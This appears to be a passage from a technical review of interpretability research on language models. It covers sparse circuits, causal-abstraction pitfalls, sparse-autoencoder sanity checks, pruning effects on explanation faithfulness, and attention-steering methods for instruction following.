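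On the "Alice and Bob" task and a task about years, the most important heads in the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 overlapped by 40 to 50 percent. That is probably well above chance, since two random sets of 20 of GPT-2's 144 heads would overlap by about 14 percent. But when a sparse head's open edges were compared with the same number of top edges in the corresponding original head, only 5 to 10 percent matched, against 2 to 5 percent for randomly paired heads. The sparse model's open edges are therefore a poor guide to where the original model attends.

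Draye and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because they wanted to reorganise the computation, not preserve it. They also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. Their position is sensible if people then use the sparse model in place of the original, but it would be a mistake to draw conclusions from the sparse model about an original that is still in use. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the need for fine-tuning as the method's drawback, but the expense of fine-tuning is a smaller problem than the change it makes to the model.

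Even the overlap between heads may overstate how much two models have in common. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense models and sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, to predict the next step of short logical proofs. When they compared the ten top-scoring heads in each circuit, the overlap between a dense and a sparse model was high. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random. A fixed rule for ties, such as taking the lowest-numbered head first, can select the same heads from two unrelated models. The overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance. Their models had sparse weights rather than sparse attention, but they showed much the same pattern as GPT-2, with similar heads and dissimilar connections.

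### Making the weights sparse

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed connections at a finer level in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

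For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched the sparse models for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed accuracy when everything outside it was held at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models with a similar loss. Removing the circuit alone badly damaged performance, so by these tests the circuits were both sufficient and necessary.

One circuit, with just 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer produces one signal that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double. A later head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit therefore explains both why the head attends to that mark and what it passes on. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers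 Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this analysis to single weights and finds that a substantial share of the non-zero ones have a recognisable role, far more than in dense models.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One of its heads has a query close to zero and constant keys, so it attends almost equally to every position. Its value responds to opening brackets, so its output is the number of opening brackets divided by the length of the text. In a later head, a high ratio signals that one list is inside another.

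Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets in 20 tokens give the same average, 0.1, as one in 10. When they lengthened the nested lists, the complete model did start to close them with a single bracket, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is strong evidence for the explanation of the sparse model, because the explanation predicted an error on new inputs. It is weaker evidence about the dense models, which could have trouble with long lists for other reasons.

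These circuits are still not fully faithful. Gao and colleagues say they fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which the experimenter replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts and swaps activations that are supposed to mean the same thing. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on children's stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a less consistent result on the third. But the circuits could misrepresent the model's attention. In the task of choosing between "he" and "she", one head in the complete model attends strongly from the last token to the person's name. In the extracted circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, so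 the circuit leaves out how the model finds the name. It still reproduces the answer because the values it keeps respond only to names, so attending to the other tokens doesn't matter.

In another task, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people. All the prompts used to extract the circuits named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Many circuits did this and almost always failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81 percent of those prompts, so it can't have been relying only on that shortcut. Drori attributes the mismatch to the extraction method, not to sparse training. Drori also replaced removed activations with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, the method used at OpenAI, but thinks that averages might have been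 more faithful.

### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

To learn about existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected them with "bridges", which translate the dense model's activations at each layer into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also runs texts through one model up to a given layer and through the other from there on, and penalises any difference from the dense model's original predictions.

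A researcher can then find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it, and apply the translated change to the dense model. When Gao and colleagues did this with a node for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat a line of code as one that should end in a colon, worked less well.

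These experiments link the explanation to the dense model much more directly than comparing circuits does. They show that the dense model uses a direction as if it encoded the type of quotation mark. They don't show that the dense model computes this information or passes it on in the same way as the sparse model, because a translation can match the two models' states at each layer even if the steps between layers differ. Testing whether the two models work the same way would require changing the corresponding steps in both.

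Another solution is to make the interpretable model good enough to use. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B to be such a model, using a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. They found that adding the concept module had a small, fixed effect on how performance improved with scale, across a thousandfold range of computing budgets. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10 percent of those of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This penalty is much smaller than the one for sparse weights, and the explanation describes the model that people use. But the concept module comes after the transformer layers, and the attention that helps produce the concepts is no sparser than in an ordinary model.

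### When diffuse attention matters

A study of very small models offers some support for the view that the attention lost in sparse training was unimportant. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 transformers, each with two single-head attention layers. The text consisted of groups of three symbols in random order, where one symbol was a common cause of the other two. Nothing in the training rewarded sparsity, but each model developed one sparse attention layer and one diffuse layer. The sparse layer came first in 31 models and second in 14.

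They then copied an attention layer's output at the current token from one run into another and measured how far the prediction moved towards that of the first run:

$$R = \frac{(\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{base}}) \cdot (\ell_{\text{donor}} - \ell_{\text{base}})}{\|\ell_{\text{donor}} - \ell_{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's scores for all possible next tokens. A value of 1 means the patch carried over the whole difference, and 0 means it carried over none. Patching the sparse layer recovered much of the difference, while patching the diffuse layer recovered almost nothing. Patching both recovered no more than patching the sparse layer alone. The rest came from the token's own vector in the residual stream, which recovered 0.469 when patched alone.

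The design of the test partly explains this result. Within the group of symbols, the paired runs differed only at the current token. A layer that spreads its attention over a long text gives that token very little weight, so its output would hardly change even if it carried useful information about earlier tokens. A separate, more convincing measurement showed that the vector at the second symbol in a group contained almost no information about the first until it passed through the sparse layer. After that, the two symbols had about equal influence.

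The diffuse layer does seem unimportant in these models, but this is not true of all models. The first head in the bracket-counting circuit has an almost uniform attention map, and the model cannot count without it. A penalty on attention edges would push a model away from this method, even though it is easy to understand. A sharp map can also leave out most of the explanation. Mohammadpour and Franke found that the sparse layer's attention depended only on the symbols' positions, not on what the symbols were. The evidence about the hidden cause came from the symbols' vectors, which the head roughly averaged. The final normalisation step then strengthened the prediction when two symbols agreed.

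## Can a wrong explanation pass the tests?

Drori extracted pronoun circuits that gave the right answers on the prompts used to find them, but many relied on a shortcut that could not account for the full model's behaviour. Wrong explanations can also pass tests that intervene on the model directly, sometimes because several explanations fit the same results, and sometimes because the search for an explanation is so flexible that it would succeed whatever the model did.

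### Two circuits for one function

XOR ("exclusive or") is a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a network has two hidden units: $N$, which is 1 when neither input is on, and $B$, which is 1 when both are. The network could then compute XOR in either of two ways:

$$y_1 = \max(0,\ 1 - N - B), \qquad y_2 = 1 - |N - B|$$

The first circuit gives 1 only when both units are off, while the second gives 1 whenever the units match.

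| Inputs | $N$ | $B$ | Normal output, both circuits | $N$ set to 0, both circuits | $B$ set to 0, both circuits | $N$ set to 1, first circuit | $N$ set to 1, second circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The circuits agree on every input and after setting either unit to zero. They differ only when both units are on, which no input can cause. But an experimenter can cause it by running the network on the inputs 1, 1 and patching in the value that $N$ has on the inputs 0, 0. The first circuit then gives 0 and the second gives 1. (Replacing $N$ with its average of 0.25 would also separate them slightly, so the choice of ablation matters here too.)

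These circuits behave differently only in states that the network never reaches in normal use. The difference matters for predicting the effects of patching, but not for understanding how the network handles real inputs.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of a network trained to compute XOR. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, there were 535.8 ways to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations. They also searched for groups of neurons that responded to patching exactly as the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms should. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

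Because there are only six hidden neurons, the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and some are probably minor variants of one another. It is more worrying that both algorithms passed an intervention test, because they describe different computations.

When Méloux and colleagues widened each layer of the network from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently from these networks, and that several explanations may be acceptable if people only need to predict or control the model.

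### Networks that agree on every observed image

When the evidence fits several explanations, we may still be able to find out what they all agree on. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) tried this with images of three handwritten digits, coloured on a scale from green to red. One digit is the pointer, which selects the left digit if its own value is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The correct output is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the observed images, large digits were always close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could succeed by reading either shape or colour.

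Networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But after edits to a single digit, they disagreed with the shape-based answer 26 percent of the time, as often as a purely colour-based rule would. More images of the same kind can't solve this. Suppose two explanations fit all the images but disagree on 40 percent of possible edits. Any set of predictions must then disagree with at least one of them on at least 20 percent of the edits, because wherever the two explanations differ, a prediction can match only one.

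The method of Khanzadeh and colleagues keeps every candidate explanation that fits the evidence so far. It makes an edit for which some candidates make different predictions, discards those that predicted the wrong output, and repeats this until no edit up to a chosen size can distinguish the remaining candidates. These may still describe different mechanisms, but they make nearly the same predictions for all edits up to that size. The method used an average of 13.6 edits per image. In all 1,728 runs where the true explanation was among the candidates, the remaining candidates' predictions were correct.

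The guarantee can fail if the true explanation is not among the candidates. In some networks, the pointer's effect bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. All the candidates made the same wrong prediction about what changing this unit would do. The method selects tests on which the candidates' predictions differ, so it had no basis for selecting this one. When experimenters could set the unit directly and the limit on edits was larger, 97 percent of runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 69 percent of these errors. Some tests should therefore be chosen regardless of whether the candidates' predictions differ.

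### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

In the main digit experiments, one known unit represented each digit. In a language model, a variable such as "which name came first" may be spread over many neurons, so researchers have to learn where it is. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, and its usual test works like this:

1. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and save a hidden state from each run.
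2. Use a reversible function, the alignment map, to rewrite each state in new coordinates, some of which should contain the variable.
3. Replace those coordinates in the base state with the ones from the source, convert the result back into a hidden state, and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

The share of matching outputs is the interchange accuracy. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the map to produce the right outputs.

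Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm can pass the test perfectly on almost any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always give different hidden states and that every output is reachable from every layer. A complicated enough map can then act like a lookup table, identifying the input and choosing a hidden state that gives the required answer, so a pass may reflect computation done by the map rather than by the network.

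Experiments on the "Alice and Bob" task confirmed this. With nonlinear maps, an algorithm that tracks the order of the names reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. For a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

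The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that it will work on new data. The researchers exposed this problem by testing on names not used in training, where accuracy was low. Another remedy is to allow only linear maps, whose accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this restriction, as it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also requires each variable to have its own block of coordinates, because matching outputs alone don't show where a variable is.

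Linear maps can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map can join two unrelated directions. One separates the inputs, for example by whether a sentence's subject is male or female, and the other changes the output, for example from "is" to "are". If the map treats the two as one variable, patching in a female subject makes a plural verb more likely. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a map like this for Pythia-1B, although English verbs don't depend on the subject's gender.

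Their second case was more plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might store whether to carry a one. Maps that only rotate the hidden state had failed to find this variable. A slightly more flexible map found two dimensions that seemed to contain it, and patching them changed the answer by 10 as expected. But removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, and the same method could also link the carry signal to changes other than 10. Other components may have compensated for the removal, but together these results suggest that the map created the link.

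### Patching through a dormant pathway

Three years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a special case of this problem. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero for every input. The third does the copying. If we patch only the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, the hidden state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction therefore seems to be where the network stores $x$, even though the patch did not change the third unit.

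They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to learn one direction in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream, both meant to represent the order of the names in the "Alice and Bob" task. The table shows the percentage by which patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100 means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
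|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | −8.0 | 123.6 |
| The learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |

When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the MLP direction, most of the patch's effect disappeared, even though that part can't affect the output by itself. When they removed the part of the residual-stream direction that the name mover heads' queries can't read, the effect changed little. They concluded that the residual-stream direction was faithful and the MLP direction was an illusion.

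In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed that this test can also reject a correct explanation. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the signal. But its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching only the remainder from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit would count as an illusion too under this test. They also noted that the MLP patch reversed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they saw as a failure to find anything.

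Their first objection is correct, so a large disconnected part isn't enough to reject a direction. The second is weaker, because several components can share a signal, and shifting nearly half of the model's preference is a lot for one component. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones. A layer with random weights can't have learned to represent the order of names, so the success of a learned patch doesn't show that the original layer had learned to represent it.

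The table also shows learned directions doing more than the whole vectors that contain them. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this is possible. If $e_{\text{part}}$ is the effect of patching one direction and $e_{\text{rest}}$ the effect of patching everything at right angles to it, then for small changes the effect of patching the whole state is

$$G \approx e_{\text{part}} + e_{\text{rest}}$$

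A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the opposite way. For film reviews in a small Qwen model, a direction learned in the last state before the output had three times the effect of the whole state, so the rest of the state must have an opposing effect roughly twice as large as the whole state's. DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training rewards it for making the desired answer ever more likely. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. Jain and Wallace's adversarial attention maps were similarly a product of the objective used to find them. A direction with a larger effect than the whole state may still be meaningful, as the residual-stream one seems to be, but the larger effect is not evidence that it isolates the concept better.

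### Features of an untrained model

An SAE doesn't need a proposed algorithm, but it can find readable features even in an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the feature.

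For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so "cat" never had the same vector twice. Scores then fell almost to chance. A random network still receives the same vector for "cat" every time, which seems to be enough for an SAE to find a feature that is active on "cat" and easy to describe.

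However, features in later layers of the trained models were typically active on a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. Scores also distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small. Heap and colleagues point out that an SAE may describe a random network correctly, since passing on a token's identity is a simple computation. A good score therefore shows that a feature is easy to describe, but not that the model learned it or uses it.

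*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model, comparing ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder was largely frozen at random values. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the ordinary SAEs were significantly better at reconstructing activations in all 30 comparisons, but significantly better at identifying known concepts with a single feature in only 21 of 30, and at changing the model's behaviour in only 20 of 30. Each comparison used three training runs, so some real differences probably went undetected. Even so, the results show that an SAE can do fairly well on these tests when many of its directions were never learned.

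### Circuits that change with the prompts

The circuit researchers find can also depend on which prompts they use. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the importance of a connection in GPT-2 small varies from prompt to prompt, even when it is measured exactly rather than estimated from gradients. Circuit methods average these scores over a sample of prompts and keep the connections above a cut-off, so small differences between samples can produce different circuits. If the cut-off is 0.50, a connection that averages 0.51 in one sample and 0.49 in another is included in the first circuit but not the second.

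*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) measured how much circuits vary between samples of prompts. It drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and found a circuit for each. The similarity score for two circuits was the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 80 of them shared, would score 80/120, or 0.67. A new method, CEAP, gave circuits that were about as faithful as those from averaging gradients over blended inputs, and at least as stable. Like ACC++, the paper found that different sentence templates use different circuits, so a circuit from mixed templates may describe none of them.

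An unstable circuit can still be right. The measure counts every connection equally, so a stable core could be surrounded by minor connections that change from sample to sample. If several components in a model can replace one another, different samples may also lead to different circuits that are all sufficient. Stability doesn't guarantee that a circuit is right either, since a method could make the same mistake on every sample.

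### Controls

A few fairly easy controls would expose most of these errors. One is to repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. If the result is just as good, it isn't evidence of something the model learned. Patching and steering experiments should be compared with a random direction of the same norm, because a large enough change in any direction can disturb the output. Matching the norm alone may not be enough, as the ESMFold ablations showed when the control also matched the direction of the change. For maps of where a model attends, the control should be random locations. When the direction is learned, researchers should also report the effect of patching the whole state.

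Held-out prompts should differ from the training prompts in their names and sentence templates, not just in their exact wording. This would have exposed the nonlinear maps that worked only on familiar names. Some wrong explanations would still pass, since the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 had its effect even on prompts with new names, objects, places and templates.

Researchers can also specify in advance the size of the circuit, the kind of ablation, the expected change in output and the result that would count against the explanation. Otherwise, they can easily find a combination that passes among dozens of circuits and several scoring methods. Some of the planned interventions should be random, because the false guarantees in the digit experiments came from testing only where the candidates disagreed.

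Interventions should both add and remove the signal a component is thought to carry. If the component does carry it, adding the signal should produce the behaviour, and removing it should weaken the behaviour unless other components compensate. Adding the supposed carry variable in Llama produced the behaviour, but removing it did not weaken the behaviour. Removal alone can also be insufficient, since setting units to zero never distinguishes the XOR circuits from each other, while switching on $N$ does.

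## Can these structures be used to predict or change behaviour?

A correct explanation doesn't always provide a way to change a model. GPT-2's name mover heads copy the right name, but because of self-repair, ablating them barely changes the model's answer. An intervention can also work for reasons that have little to do with the explanation that motivated it.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines an edit that earlier researchers used to make the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful. They chose 16 of the model's 1,024 heads, whose outputs let a simple classifier tell true answers from false ones, and added a "truthful" direction to each. The same edit was much less effective at 16 random heads, which seemed to confirm that the model represents truthfulness in the chosen ones.

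Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. At the chosen heads, the trained edit worked about as well as fine-tuning attention weights throughout the model. But trained edits at random heads were often just as good. Of 24 single heads picked at random, there were five where editing that head alone was enough, and the classifier did not do well on any of them. The chosen heads may still contain information about truthfulness, but successful steering is poor evidence that the behaviour depends on them in particular. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) similarly argues that successfully editing a model at one location doesn't show that the location is necessary or the best one to edit.

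### Removing heads and layers

People who prune models to make them smaller and faster need to know which parts they can remove, but not what those parts do. Kadem and Zheng describe two studies from 2019. Michel and colleagues removed heads from BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little. Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 heads they tested in a translation model, and its score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations, fell by no more than 0.15 points. Pruning could remove some heads with clear attention patterns but had to keep some whose patterns were obscure.

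In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 whole attention layers from each of five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They started with the layers whose outputs were most similar to their inputs, and tested the models on eight datasets after each removal.

To measure faithfulness, they scored the input words with SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the language model's responses to altered inputs. They then removed the highest-scoring 10 to 50 percent of words and measured the fall in the model's confidence, called comprehensiveness. The table shows accuracy and LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

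| Attention layers removed | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 2 7B, comprehensiveness | Llama 3 8B, accuracy | Llama 3 8B, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.777 | 0.282 | 0.821 | 0.384 |
| 1 | 0.777 | 0.267 | 0.820 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.779 | 0.294 | 0.822 | 0.342 |
| 8 | 0.765 | 0.112 | 0.823 | 0.336 |
| 12 | 0.747 | 0.076 | 0.800 | 0.333 |
| 16 | 0.646 | −0.004 | 0.807 | 0.373 |

After eight layers were removed, Llama 2 was almost as accurate as before, but the words LIME picked out mattered much less to its confidence. Llama 3's explanations lost most of their comprehensiveness after one layer was removed and regained it after four. The researchers counted 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method in which pruning made explanations less faithful. Agreement with words that people had marked as relevant changed little, so the explanations stayed plausible. However,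 that comparison used only 23 texts per dataset, and the annotators often disagreed.

Pruning also worsened calibration in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. But the Qwen models became better calibrated on sentiment tasks.

These results concern LIME and SHAP, not attention maps. Tropeano and colleagues also acknowledge that comprehensiveness depends on the model's confidence. If a pruned model starts out less confident, its confidence has less room to fall, so some of the decline may reflect a change in confidence rather than a worse explanation. Either way, a faithfulness test on the original model is not enough to show that explanations of the pruned model are faithful.

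### Pushing attention towards function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) redistributed attention instead of removing it. They suspected that function words, which they define as articles, prepositions and punctuation, help models carry information across a sentence. They ran six experiments, mainly on GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

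The first measured how attention falls with distance. On average, a token 50 positions back got 90 percent less attention than a token 5 positions back in GPT-2, 85 percent less in the smaller Llama and 79 percent less in OPT. Part of this decline is arithmetic, since each position divides a fixed total of attention among all earlier ones.

In the second experiment, they replaced function words with line breaks and measured the probability of a later word. As a control, they replaced the same number of content words. Replacing prepositions lowered this probability more than the control did at 16 of 21 distances in OPT, 7 of 20 in GPT-2 and none in the smaller Llama. But line breaks also have a structural role, and repeating the experiment sometimes gave effects twice as large.

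Next they inserted commas between content words to roughly mark clause boundaries. At a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007, while random content words lowered it by 0.029. They also inserted the random words at random positions, so position may explain part of the difference. The fourth experiment found that 96 to 98 percent of other tokens are close to at least one function word, which mostly confirms that function words are common.

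The central experiment added a constant of up to 2 to the attention scores of function words in every head and layer. With the largest constant, the average weight on function words five positions back rose by 16 percent in OPT (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and 24 percent in the smaller Llama (from 0.0112 to 0.0139), so the intervention moved only a small part of the models' total attention. One might expect larger increases, because in a head that gives function words 30 percent of its attention, adding 2 to their scores would raise that share to 76 percent.

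If attention to function words helps models retain context, this change should have made performance decline less with distance. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama showed no reliable improvement. The larger Llama did worse by up to 5 percentage points, but in only two runs. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90. Dangal and Shakya confirmed that attention had moved at a distance of five tokens but did not check other distances, so it may not have moved much at the longer ones.

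The last experiment gave models four invented facts and tested whether they ranked the right name above the other three, which random guessing would do 25 percent of the time. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84 percent of trials and the smaller Llama in 58.5 percent, while GPT-2 stayed below chance. OPT's attention falls more slowly with distance than Llama's, so OPT's lead is what we would expect from their attention, although Dangal and Shakya say it is the opposite. Their better evidence of a mismatch between attention and accuracy is that OPT and Llama both improved from about 36 percent as the fact moved from 10 to 80 tokens back, while attention to distant tokens fell. But moving the fact also changed the spacing between all the facts.

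They conclude that function words matter because of the information in their vectors, not the attention they get. The comma experiment fits this, since a new comma gives the model another position where it can gather information. But changing attention in the same direction in every head could easily help some heads and harm others, so the lack of overall benefit doesn't show that attention to function words is unimportant in every head.

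### Steering attention towards marked text

Adding attention works better when a person marks the text that matters. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) set a target minimum $\psi^*$ for the share of attention that marked text gets in every head. If the current share $\psi$ is lower, their method, SpotLight, adds $\log(\psi^*/\psi)$ to the score of each marked token. With a current share of 5 percent and a target of 10 percent, this doubles the tokens' weight before the softmax rescales it, so their share becomes 0.10/1.05, or about 9.5 percent.

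On IFEval, which tests instructions such as a minimum length, SpotLight raised the proportion of prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction from 42 to 51 percent. PASTA, an earlier method that steers only selected heads, reached 44 percent. SpotLight also raised the model's score on HotpotQA, a test of combining facts from several passages, from 0.54 to 0.59. But the researchers marked the supporting facts for SpotLight, while the unsteered model got no such hint. Pointing out those facts in the prompt might have achieved some of the same gain.

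Three other methods have comparisons that don't use attention. InstABoost, which Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) present in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, adds the same constant to the scores of all instruction tokens in every head. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) instead change the keys of marked tokens in selected heads. Their method, SEKA, replaces each key $k$ with

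$$k' = k + gPk$$

where $P$ keeps the part of the key that lies along directions associated with relevance, and $g$ sets the strength. They found these directions by pairing the same text with relevant and irrelevant questions.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, edit the values, so the head copies more from some tokens and less from others. Their method, V-Steer, handles cases where a user's instruction conflicts with a system instruction, which should take priority. It calculates how much each instruction contributes through each head to the first predicted token. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more, it multiplies the system instruction's values by 3.5 and the user instruction's values by 0.25.

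The table gives success rates in percent. It compares InstABoost with steering vectors added to hidden states, SEKA with adjusted output scores or asterisks around the marked text, and V-Steer with a sentence emphasizing the system instruction.

| Task | Model | Ordinary prompt | Best alternative without attention steering | Attention-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a persona | Llama 3 8B | 86.0 | 58.5 | InstABoost 92.5 |
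| Expressing an emotion | Llama 3 8B | 69.3 | 52.7 | InstABoost 88.0 |
| Answering questions | Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.0 | InstABoost 62.5 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Llama 3 8B | 64.0 | 48.0 | InstABoost 62.0 |
| Using a new fact over an old one | Qwen3 4B | 45.0 | 65.2 | SEKA 99.0 |
| Changing pronouns | Qwen3 4B | 93.1 | 95.8 | SEKA 95.2 |
| Following the system over the user | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 10.8 | V-Steer 85.6 |

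The largest gains came on tasks where the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of text and the method was set to favour the one the model should follow. InstABoost didn't help with avoiding toxicity or answering questions, and increasing attention to an instruction can't give a model knowledge it lacks. Asterisks alone were slightly better than SEKA at changing pronouns.

SEKA's success is also weak evidence that its directions represent relevance. With random directions in the same heads, Qwen3 4B still used the new fact 95.0 percent of the time, probably because a random projection keeps, on average, a fixed fraction of the query-key product. If it keeps half the dimensions and $g$ is 0.5, a score of 2 rises to 2.5 on average, whatever the directions represent. But the choice of directions sometimes matters a great deal. On Gemma 3 12B, random directions reached only 63.1 percent, compared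 with 98.9 percent for the learned ones.

Guardieiro and colleagues also cite work that uses attention maps to detect answers that the source text doesn't support, or to detect attacks. A detector needs only a reliable correlation between attention and what it detects, so it could work even if the maps were unfaithful.

### Whole maps, single heads and features

InstABoost and the function-word experiment both add a constant to scores in every head, so the number of heads an intervention changes doesn't by itself separate the successes from the failures. Instructions state what the output should be like, while function words have many different roles, so the same change is much more likely to help when applied to instructions.

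Which heads are steered can still matter. Zeng and colleagues compared several choices on another version of the system-versus-user task, where the unsteered model followed the system 6.8 percent of the time. Steering the heads that V-Steer selected raised this to 83.5 percent, while steering a random half raised it to 58.6 percent. Steering only the heads it rejected gave 5.4 percent. This is good evidence that the calculated contributions identify heads that matter to the conflict. But steering every head gave 83.9 percent, so the selection wasn't needed for high accuracy. It helped by making repetitive, broken text rarer (0.02 percent of outputs instead of 0.29 percent).

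V-Steer also did better than changing the attention weights, perhaps partly because softmax weights must sum to 1, so raising some lowers the others. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the system instruction, 0.2 to the user's instruction and 0.2 to the rest of the prompt. Multiplying the first two weights by 3.5 and 0.25 and then rescaling reduces the rest's share from 0.2 to 0.085. Applying the same factors to the value vectors instead leaves the rest's contribution unchanged, so the model is less likely to lose information it needs.

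Value steering also has drawbacks. When a version of V-Steer suppressed the user's whole message, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.1 to 57.6. Zeng and colleagues also found that very strong steering could improve safety scores by making the output incoherent, so a better safety score alone doesn't show that steering worked.

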